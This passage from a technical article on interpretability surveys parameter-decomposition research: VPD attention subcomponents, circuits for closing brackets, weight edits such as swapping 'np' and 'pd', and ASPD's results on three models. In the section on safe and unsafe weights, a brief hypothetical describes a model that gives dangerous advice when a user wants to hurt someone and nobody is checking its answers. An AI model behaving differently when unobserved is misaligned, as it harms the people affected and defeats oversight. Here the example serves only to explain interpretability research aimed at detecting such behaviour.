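| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The last figure is the lowest because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions times that of their write directions. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.53 in both directions therefore score 0.28. Untrained subcomponents score 0.01, so the runs do agree to some extent. Some subcomponents may also recur almost exactly despite the low average, as transcoder latents that matched neurons did. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only slightly, to 0.32.

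VPD therefore finds about the same number of subcomponents each time, but not the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many different faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. If so, two teams could decompose the same network differently and both be right, which can't happen with machine code.

### One pair of subcomponents across several heads

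Attention is where parameter decomposition has added most to what transcoders could show. An attention head uses four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns each earlier token's vector into a key. Their dot product is the score that determines how much the current token attends to the earlier one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies.

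Each layer of this model has six heads, and their matrices sit side by side in one large matrix. VPD splits the large matrix, so a query subcomponent has one read direction, and its write direction has a separate section for each head. This also splits the attention scores. In head $h$, the score between token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(V_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(U_c^h\cdot R_{t-s}\,U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_s),$$

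where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly each token's vector points along the read direction. The middle factor is fixed by the weights and depends only on the head and on the distance between the tokens, through a rotation $R$ that many language models use to keep track of position.

The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which gives 720 pairs, compared with 100 million pairs per head in a model with 10,000 features on each token. One pair interacts especially strongly. Each of its two subcomponents has the largest weights in its matrix and is important on nearly every token, the query subcomponent on 96.7% and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

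A two-dimensional example shows how a rotation can do this. The model turns the key by 60° for each token of distance, and the key's write direction starts 60° behind the query's.

| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between query and key | 60° | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
| Middle factor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The factor is highest for the token just before the current one. With only one pair of dimensions, the pattern would repeat every six tokens, but each head of this model has 64 pairs, which rotate at different speeds. The sum of their contributions can be high for recent tokens and low for everything further back.

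Many language models have a previous-token head, which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. This model has one in its second layer that gives about 60% of its attention to that token, and a researcher analysing the model head by head would probably stop there. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and the query-key pair interacts strongly at short distances in those heads too. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched off the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Switching off any other query subcomponent in the layer had no visible effect on average attention. Subtracting only this pair's term from the attention scores also removed the attention to recent tokens.

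So one pair of subcomponents performs the operation "attend to the last few tokens" across several heads. The heads seem to copy different information, since they mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. This could let the layer copy more information than one head can, although the researchers call the evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a different key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest for tokens further back, at a distance that varies by head, so the layer can look up the last comma or line break.

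Another query subcomponent responds strongly to almost every verb like "is" or "seems". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there" and "here", and its importance is usually high only when one of these words came earlier, as in "it is" or "there are". In "she is", the query subcomponent usually makes no difference. The operation isn't very precise and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

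### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text `< u , v` to follow a prediction through the whole model. The model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance scores for this one prediction to find the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps the probability high.

When the scores were used directly as masks, 14 subcomponents were enough to produce the correct prediction. The main path runs from the opening bracket through the first layer's MLP to the third layer's attention, which copies the information to the "v". The MLPs in the third and fourth layers then raise the probability of the closing bracket.

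The prediction fails completely once a search can switch the other subcomponents on and off. When the researchers included the search in the training, they needed 158 subcomponents, and the larger set revealed a step missing from the main path. In the second layer, the query subcomponent for recent tokens helps copy information about the opening bracket to the "v". In the third layer, this information helps trigger a more specific query, which looks for an opening bracket further back. The two layers therefore work partly in series.

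Switching subcomponents off in the original model confirmed that these steps matter:

| Switched off in the original model | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Second layer's attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Third layer's attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| One subcomponent of the fourth layer's MLP | 0.158 |
| One subcomponent of the third layer's MLP | 0.243 |
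| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

Without the third layer's attention outputs, the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket, and the probability of a round one rises from 0.079 to 0.279. So this layer helps determine which kind of bracket to close.

The researchers also removed the second layer's attention outputs from the set of 158. When they used the importance scores as masks, the probability of the closing bracket stayed at about 1, as if the second layer didn't matter. Under the search it fell to 0.021, much closer to the result in the original model.

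They found the same pattern with "The princess lost", where the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. A set of six subcomponents raised this to 0.895 because it left out the subcomponents that favour other words. Under the search, the probability fell below 0.0005, while a set of 150 subcomponents still gave 0.443 under the same search. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much existing work on circuits, which usually looks for a small set of parts that can produce the right output without the rest.

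That criticism seems fair, but the larger numbers aren't exact counts either. The size of each set depends on how heavily the training penalises importance, and the researchers used different penalties for different prompts. They also used only four steps of search here, and even so the set of 150 lost a quarter of the original probability. A more thorough search would probably require more subcomponents.

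### A graph that cannot be run

The researchers draw the connections between the subcomponents in such a set as an attribution graph. The strength of the connection from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_{c'}$ is how strongly the activations point along the read direction of $c'$, and $g_{c'}$ is the causal importance of $c'$. The derivative measures how much the reading of $c$ changes when the reading of $c'$ changes slightly. The star means the calculation blocks every path through other subcomponents, so it includes only direct effects.

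As in APD, attributions based on derivatives can badly understate the effect of switching something off. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 10 and 0, and one pair of subcomponents supplies the entire 10. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.99995. Small changes in the score barely affect that weight, so the attribution, which is the score times the weight's derivative, is only about 0.0005. But switching off the pair would make the two scores equal and cut the weight to 0.5.

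A more basic limit is that the graph gives the strength of each connection but not how the connections combine. In the bracket example, two subcomponents in the fourth layer's MLP feed a third that raises the probability of the closing angle bracket. The graph shows that both contribute, but not whether the network needs both or either alone would be enough. That depends on what the neurons between them and the third subcomponent do with the sum of their inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

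They acknowledge this limit. A full explanation would be a computational graph, from which somebody could calculate the output without the original model, whereas an attribution graph only tracks influence. The subcomponents can be run because they are pieces of weight matrices that fit into the original architecture. But the result is still a network with thousands of neurons, and the attribution graph, which is the part people can read, can't be run.

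### Editing a model through its subcomponents

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and inactive on colons elsewhere. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". To do this, they kept the read direction and replaced the write direction:

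$$W'=W-\Big(U+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting $UV^\top$ removes the old subcomponent. The new term also has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and the new term raises the score of "o".

The edit worked, but fine-tuning on enough examples worked better. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the edit did. The researchers had also picked an easy case, since the model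 has a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons. However, the manual edit was the first technique they tried, and it needed no training on examples of the new behaviour.

A 2026 hackathon project at Goodfire combined the two approaches on the same model. A researcher tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German by training only a multiplier for each of 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. This worked better than LoRA when there was little German training text and worse when there was more. Both methods also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, because the researcher had mistakenly set up the training to protect only English.

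The subcomponents' labels showed what had gone wrong. Most of the 16 were about foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The researcher then trained only that subcomponent's multiplier, a single number. With a negative multiplier, the model's predictions on German fell to the level of blind guessing after about 4 tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for the LoRAs. There was little damage to English. Performance on French and Spanish barely changed, but Italian got worse, probably because the subcomponent wasn't purely German despite its label.

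The researcher pointed out that the comparison is unfair to LoRA, since the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. Nobody tested whether an SAE latent for German could do the same job, which would also be useful to know. The repair is the more interesting result, because a correct label let someone notice an unintended effect and remove it without any data on French or Spanish. A slightly wrong label explains the damage that remained.

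### Decomposing a model for chosen inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers decompose only what it uses on a few inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) did this before VPD existed, using an extended version of SPD. It starts with a toy transformer that has two attention layers with one head each, trained on random sequences in which a special token appears twice. After the second appearance, the model has to repeat the token that followed the first, much as GPT-2 small does when it completes the second "WebM". To do this, the model first has to record, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. Then, at the last position, it has to find that record and copy the token stored there.

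SPD found the circuit one would expect. It has one subcomponent for each of the two query matrices, the two key matrices and the first value matrix. The second value matrix has 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

They then applied the method to GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Across both, 96 subcomponents were active. In the first layer's MLP, two responded only to parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Removing the directions for one name from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. The edit worked only from athlete to sport, since the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

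Using so few inputs creates a problem. Take the layer from the previous section that doubles the first entry of its input and triples the second, and suppose that a researcher tests only the input (1, 0). The piece

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

gives the correct output, (2, 0), and the rest of the matrix contributes nothing, so the split passes every test. But on the input (0, 1), removing this piece changes the output from (0, 3) to (−5, 3). The 5 is arbitrary, because nothing in the data constrains it.

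*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) fixes this by training on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without relying on the remainder of each matrix, which a search switches off by varying amounts. On ordinary text, the remainder stays on. The penalty on importance applies to both streams, so training favours subcomponents that the network can do without on ordinary text. In the example, this removes the 5, because without it the piece is not needed on (0, 1).

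They tested the method on the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They used two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random starting points gave similar subcomponents, with especially close read directions. This is a better result than VPD's on the whole model, though two short prompts are a much easier test. Of the 77 subcomponents for both prompts together, 69 closely matched subcomponents from runs on a single prompt.

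For CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages, the method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model with only these subcomponents predicted CSS reasonably well, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6. On other languages the divergence was 2 or more, and for English the model mostly predicted the word "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, including one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

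Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied the two Python prompts in a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token table. They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered only for "np" or only for "pd". Removing either group destroyed the matching completion and left the model's other predictions almost unchanged. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without the ordinary text, every subcomponent had heavy side effects on other text, as the example with the 5 would suggest.

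In their strictest test, the researchers swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member for "np" and one for "pd". If a subcomponent is a rule with a condition and an action, this should exchange the actions. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside real code. Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it had already expected "np" or "pd" for other reasons. Training had not optimized the subcomponents to withstand such a swap, but the researchers tried only these two pairs.

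They caution that short memorised phrases are easy targets, and that removing knowledge about the world will probably take more work. Networks also sometimes do the same job in several redundant ways, so a targeted decomposition could reproduce the output with one mechanism and leave the others hidden in the remainder.

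## Whether an operation can be described without naming what it acts on

The swap of "np" and "pd" made sense as a test because the researchers could say what each subcomponent responded to and what it wrote. Olah makes a general claim of this kind about weights, and it is the main argument for looking for features first:

1. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one.
2. So nobody can understand a weight without understanding the activations at both ends of it.
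3. Activation vectors have too many dimensions for anyone to understand them whole, so researchers have to break them into pieces that make sense separately.
4. Finding these pieces, the features, therefore comes before reading the weights.

Olah allows an exception for attention-only transformers. In these networks, unlike in most, researchers can use linearity to describe every operation in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, much as a programmer can describe some functions by their arguments and return value.

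### What the manual supplies

Assembly code is an apparent counterexample to step 2. A reader can tell what ADD EAX, 7 does without knowing whether the number in EAX is a date or a score, but only because the manual defines ADD. Without the manual, the reader would have to compare the registers before and after the instruction runs to learn what the byte 05 does. Interpretability researchers are in this position when they study weights.

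Step 4 is weaker, because operations also help determine what the variables are. The four bytes FF FF FF FF stand for −1 if a program treats them as a signed number, and for 4,294,967,295 if it doesn't. If the program compares them with 1, the instruction JL ("jump if less"), which is for signed numbers, will jump, and JB ("jump if below"), which is for unsigned numbers, will not. We can tell which number the programmer meant from the choice of jump, but not from the bytes alone.

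Olah concedes this point, and the note gives an example of operations shaping variables. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, nonlinearities act on single neurons, which encourages features to line up with neurons. So steps 1 to 3 show that researchers need features to understand weights, but they don't show that features have to come first.

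Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition at Goodfire, describes the approach as "putting computations first and representations second" in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. For example, an image dataset may contain cats in two positions, and a researcher may find a group of activations for each position. If the network computes the same thing for both groups, Sharkey would say it has one cat variable.

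### How much the weights show by themselves

A description of a rank-one piece of a weight matrix contains almost no information if it doesn't name what the piece acts on. The piece measures its input along a read direction and writes a proportional amount along a write direction. All 9,972 subcomponents that VPD uses in its language model do this. If the input and output are different spaces, changing coordinates in each can turn any rank-one matrix into any other of the same shape. The pieces differ only in their two directions, which are operands in the comparison with machine code.

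Larger pieces can have a recognizable operation of their own. Sharkey's example is a network that places the days of the week around a circle, so that one rotation turns any day into the next. That rotation $M$ turns the plane by 360°/7, or about 51°, and therefore

$$M^7=I.$$

Applying $M$ seven times returns every point to where it started. This is true in any coordinates, as long as the input and output use the same ones. So someone could learn from the numbers in $M$ that the operation has a cycle of seven before knowing that it acts on days.

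The difficulty is finding $M$. It would act on two dimensions of a space with hundreds or thousands, and we can pick out those two only because the activations for weekdays lie there. The network may also use the same days in other ways. Sharkey points out that a prompt about the day after Tuesday requires the rotation, while a sentence that just needs the word "Monday" may require a single direction.

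Researchers who decompose weights mostly label the pieces by the text on which they are active. Bushnaq and colleagues list several from the second attention layer of their model:

| Subcomponent of | Active on |
|---|---|
| Value matrix | Coordinating conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but" |
| Value matrix | Words for positions in time and, to a lesser extent, space |
| Key matrix | Line breaks and the marker for the end of a text |
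| Output matrix | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

These labels name represented quantities, as the labels of SAE latents do. A value subcomponent helps determine what attention copies from a token, so the first subcomponent's operation might be "when a later token attends to a conjunction, pass on that it is one". Its label gives only the condition, and some labels omit even that. For example, two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are, and the automatic labelling method missed this.

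The pair of subcomponents that attends to the last few tokens is an exception. Both are active almost everywhere, so a list of the texts that activate them would be useless as a label, and Bushnaq and colleagues relied on the weights to identify the pair. This is probably the clearest case so far of an operation in a language model that can be named without mentioning any content.

Even so, they admit that they "cheat slightly" by using the data to find the sign of each subcomponent's average activation. Reversing the signs of both directions of a subcomponent leaves its weights unchanged, since $(-U)(-V)^\top=UV^\top$. The weights alone therefore can't show whether two subcomponents usually raise or lower the attention score.

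### The same weights, safe and unsafe

In the January 2025 discussion of SAEs, one commenter gave a practical reason to care about representations. Someone can know everything about the weights of a classifier that distinguishes A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

Suppose the output of the two-neuron AND network unlocks an account, where $a$ means "the password is correct" and $b$ means "the owner has confirmed". The network is then a security check. If the output instead makes a model give dangerous advice, where $a$ means "the user wants to hurt somebody" and $b$ means "nobody is checking the answers", the same weights are a serious problem.

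The two researchers who started the discussion had said that the weights contain a model's entire functional structure, because they are the model. Those weights include the ones that compute $a$ from the text. A language model takes in tokens and outputs scores for tokens, and anyone can look up the tokens. In principle, somebody could work out what $a$ stands for by tracing it back to the tokens and forward to the scores, as a reverse engineer does with an unnamed variable. But the commenter is right about any piece taken out of its network, and in practice researchers study pieces.

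The commenter also doubted that inspecting a model could ever reveal that it lacks a concept it ought to have. This is a good objection to a dictionary of features, where a missing entry may only mean that the dictionary's training didn't find it. A complete list of operations would do better, just as a reverse engineer with a program's full code can establish that it never checks a password. The need for a complete list is a good practical reason to ask that the operations account for all the weights.

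### A gate that doubles as a feature

If features and operations depend on each other, researchers can try to learn them together. *Weights Read and Write Features* proposed a way to do this in September 2026, called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It treats a component of a weight matrix $W$ as a triple: a read direction $v_c$, a gate $g_c$ and a write direction $u_c$. For an input $x$, the components together approximate the matrix's output as

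$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c.$$

A component's read direction determines what information it takes in, its gate determines when it takes part, and its write direction determines where the result goes. VPD's subcomponents have the same form, with causal importance as the gate. But a separate transformer predicts VPD's gate, and nothing connects that gate to any particular feature.

Ideally, training would connect each component to a few features by experiment. For a feature downstream of the matrix, the experiment would switch off the component and measure how much the feature changes. For an upstream feature, it would remove the feature and measure how much the gate changes. With 36,864 components and as many features, there would be about 1.36 billion pairs to test at every training step.

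ASPD avoids the experiments by using one list of numbers for both purposes. An encoder like that of an SAE reads the residual stream $r$ near the matrix and produces a sparse list of latents $s$. Latent number $c$ is a feature of the stream, and it also opens the gate of component number $c$, so $g_c$ is 1 when $s_c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|Wx-\hat y\|^2+\lambda_{\text{act}}\,\mathbb E\,\|r-d(s)\|^2+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}}(s),$$

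where $d$ is a decoder that rebuilds the stream from the latents. The first term makes the components reproduce what the matrix does, and the second makes the gates a usable dictionary of features. In practice, a rule that keeps an average of 32 latents active per token replaces the third term. Unlike VPD, which trains on the model's final output, ASPD gets its training signal directly at the matrix, so the signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

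Separating the gate from the read direction makes a component more flexible than a transcoder latent. Suppose one direction in the stream represents how warm the weather is, positive for warm and negative for cold, and the matrix passes this on. A component whose gate opens on text about the weather can read −1.5 on a freezing day and write −1.5. A transcoder latent is active only when its reading is positive, so the transcoder needs a second latent for cold weather.

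### Results on three matrices

The researchers decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models: the input matrix of the first MLP in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix from the middle of Qwen-3-8B. For each matrix, they compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder trained on that matrix alone.

To test readability, they used much the same odd-one-out test as Bushnaq and colleagues, in which random guessing scores 0.20. To test editing, they trained an independent SAE on the matrix's output, picked a feature, and subtracted from the weights the components that most affected that feature. They measured the chosen feature's share of the total change across all features, then divided it by the share for an edit of randomly selected components.

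| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Readability: single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Readability: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing relative to random: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing relative to random: single-matrix transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing relative to random: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma. Its developers had found its components about as readable as transcoder latents on their own small model, but only after ignoring low importance scores. In these tests, the same filter raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small but barely helped on Gemma (0.22) or Qwen (0.26). Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD helped only a little. ASPD's developers ran these tests on single matrices, so it is unclear whether VPD fails on larger models or needs different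 settings there.

The readability scores are also less informative about weights than they seem. The test is based on when a component is active, and in ASPD an encoder trained much like an SAE determines that. A high score therefore mainly shows that the encoder has found readable features. The component's read and write directions could be poor without lowering the score.

In a more direct test, the researchers paired each component with the output feature it affected most, and a language model rated how similar in meaning their activating texts were, on a scale from 1 to 3. ASPD's pairs scored higher than random pairs by 1.02 points on GPT-2 small, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen. VPD's margins were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. So what ASPD's components write has something to do with their labels, though the connection is loose on Gemma.

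Only the editing test depends on whether the components are really in the weights, and its ratios don't show how small the effects are. On Qwen, only 5.3% of the total change fell on the chosen feature. The single-matrix transcoder reached 5.0%, but its ratio is much lower because random edits with its components did better.

### A transcoder as a decomposition of weights

*Weights Read and Write Features* claims that a transcoder is a special case of its method, and therefore a form of parameter decomposition. The derivation is short. A ReLU is a gate multiplied by its own input, because

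$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\mathbb I[z>0]\,z,$$

where $\mathbb I[z>0]$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For a latent with read direction $e$, write direction $d$ and no bias, this gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e\cdot x)\,d=\mathbb I[e\cdot x>0]\,(d\,e^\top)\,x.$$

A transcoder latent is a rank-one matrix $d\,e^\top$ with a gate that turns it on or off. In ASPD's terms, $v_c=e$ and $u_c=d$, the gate is computed from the matrix's own input instead of the residual stream, and $\lambda_{\text{act}}$ is zero. On any given input, the transcoder is the sum of the rank-one matrices whose gates are on.

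The paper omits the bias for simplicity, but it is easy to put back. The latent from the earlier table reads along (1, 0) with a bias of −0.5 and writes along (0, 2). On the input (2, 0), its matrix gives (0, 4) and the bias adds the constant (0, −1), for a total of (0, 3), as before.

The derivation yields pieces of the right shape only when the transcoder replaces a single matrix, as in the paper's experiments. When a transcoder replaces a whole MLP, its latents run from the MLP's input to its output. The MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so it has no single matrix from input to output from which to subtract $d\,e^\top$.

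The right shape isn't enough either. Return to the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the data contain only positive multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here is a transcoder that reproduces $W$ perfectly on all of them:

| Latent | Read direction | Write direction | Rank-one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −5) | (2, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix}2&-10\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| 2 | (−5, 1) | (0, 3) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-15&3\end{pmatrix}$ |

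On (1, 0), the readings are 1 and −5, so only latent 1 is active, and it writes (2, 0). On (0, 1), only latent 2 is active, and it writes (0, 3). Both labels would be correct. But the sum of the two matrices is very different from $W$, and on (1, 1) both latents are off, so the transcoder gives (0, 0) where $W$ gives (2, 3). Subtracting latent 1's matrix from $W$ to remove its effect on (1, 0) would also change the output on (0, 1) from (0, 3) to (10, 3).

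Requiring the pieces to add up to $W$ rules this out. ASPD has no such requirement, and its loss tests a read direction only on tokens where the gate is open, so it has the same freedom. One can always define a remainder as whatever is missing from the sum, but without the any-combination rule nothing keeps that remainder small or unimportant. The paper's tests don't measure how much of a matrix the components leave out.

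The researchers left out both conditions because they seemed to do harm. When they added them one at a time to the single-matrix transcoder, readability fell:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Pieces must add up to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random ablations must leave the output unchanged | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The extra losses may make training harder. A more worrying possibility is that some of the pieces were readable because nothing tied them to the weights, so they could follow the features of the activations instead. The results can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers didn't try either condition on ASPD itself. They still think the ablation rule has important benefits, because it is meant to produce parts that one can edit independently and it prevents feature splitting.

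### One label for three operations

The researchers also decomposed each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components and used them to study the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small completes it with "Mary", and earlier researchers had identified the attention heads responsible. One of these heads, in the fourth layer, attends from the second "John" to the first.

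To save computation, the query, key and value matrices of a layer share their gates. Component 1178 of the fourth layer therefore has the same gate in all three matrices, and the label is "John" each time. Its jobs differ:

| Matrix | What the "John" component contributes |
|---|---|
| Query | At the second "John", it helps the head look for an earlier one |
| Key | At the first "John", it lets the head find that token |
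| Value | At the first "John", it supplies information for the head to copy |

The copied information then feeds a component of the output matrix that is active on repeated names. The architecture, rather than the label, distinguishes the three jobs, because it determines what a query, a key and a value are for. "Look for John" is one of the architecture's operations with a learned operand.

The gate can also describe the result of an operation rather than its condition. For output matrices, the researchers chose to have the encoder read the stream after the attention layer has written to it, because the stream before the layer wouldn't reflect what attention had just moved. A label such as "repeated name" may therefore describe information the head has just written.

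For a rank-one component, then, "representation" and "operation" seem to be two ways of describing the same unit. Its read and write directions define two quantities, and its operation maps the first to the second. The features at both ends belong in an explanation because components write and read them. A name based on the unit's gate resembles an SAE label, while a name that includes both ends is closer to an instruction.

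The two readings differ when many features pass through the same unit. The next-day rotation applies to all seven days, and the pair that attends to recent tokens applies to any text. Similarly, in the GPT-2 decomposition, the four strongest pairs of query and key components in a head that attends to the previous token consist of components that are active on nearly every token of the sentence, which the researchers call "dense". Describing such a unit by its operands would mean listing them all, so the operation needs its own name.

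Methods that look for rank-one pieces make this kind of unit hard to find, because they can return a rotation only as two or more pieces that always work together. Bushnaq and colleagues can group such pieces afterwards but seldom did so in their analysis, because subcomponents usually made sense on their own. However, they made sense mostly as labels for text, and by that standard each half of the rotation would look fine too, probably with the label "days of the week".
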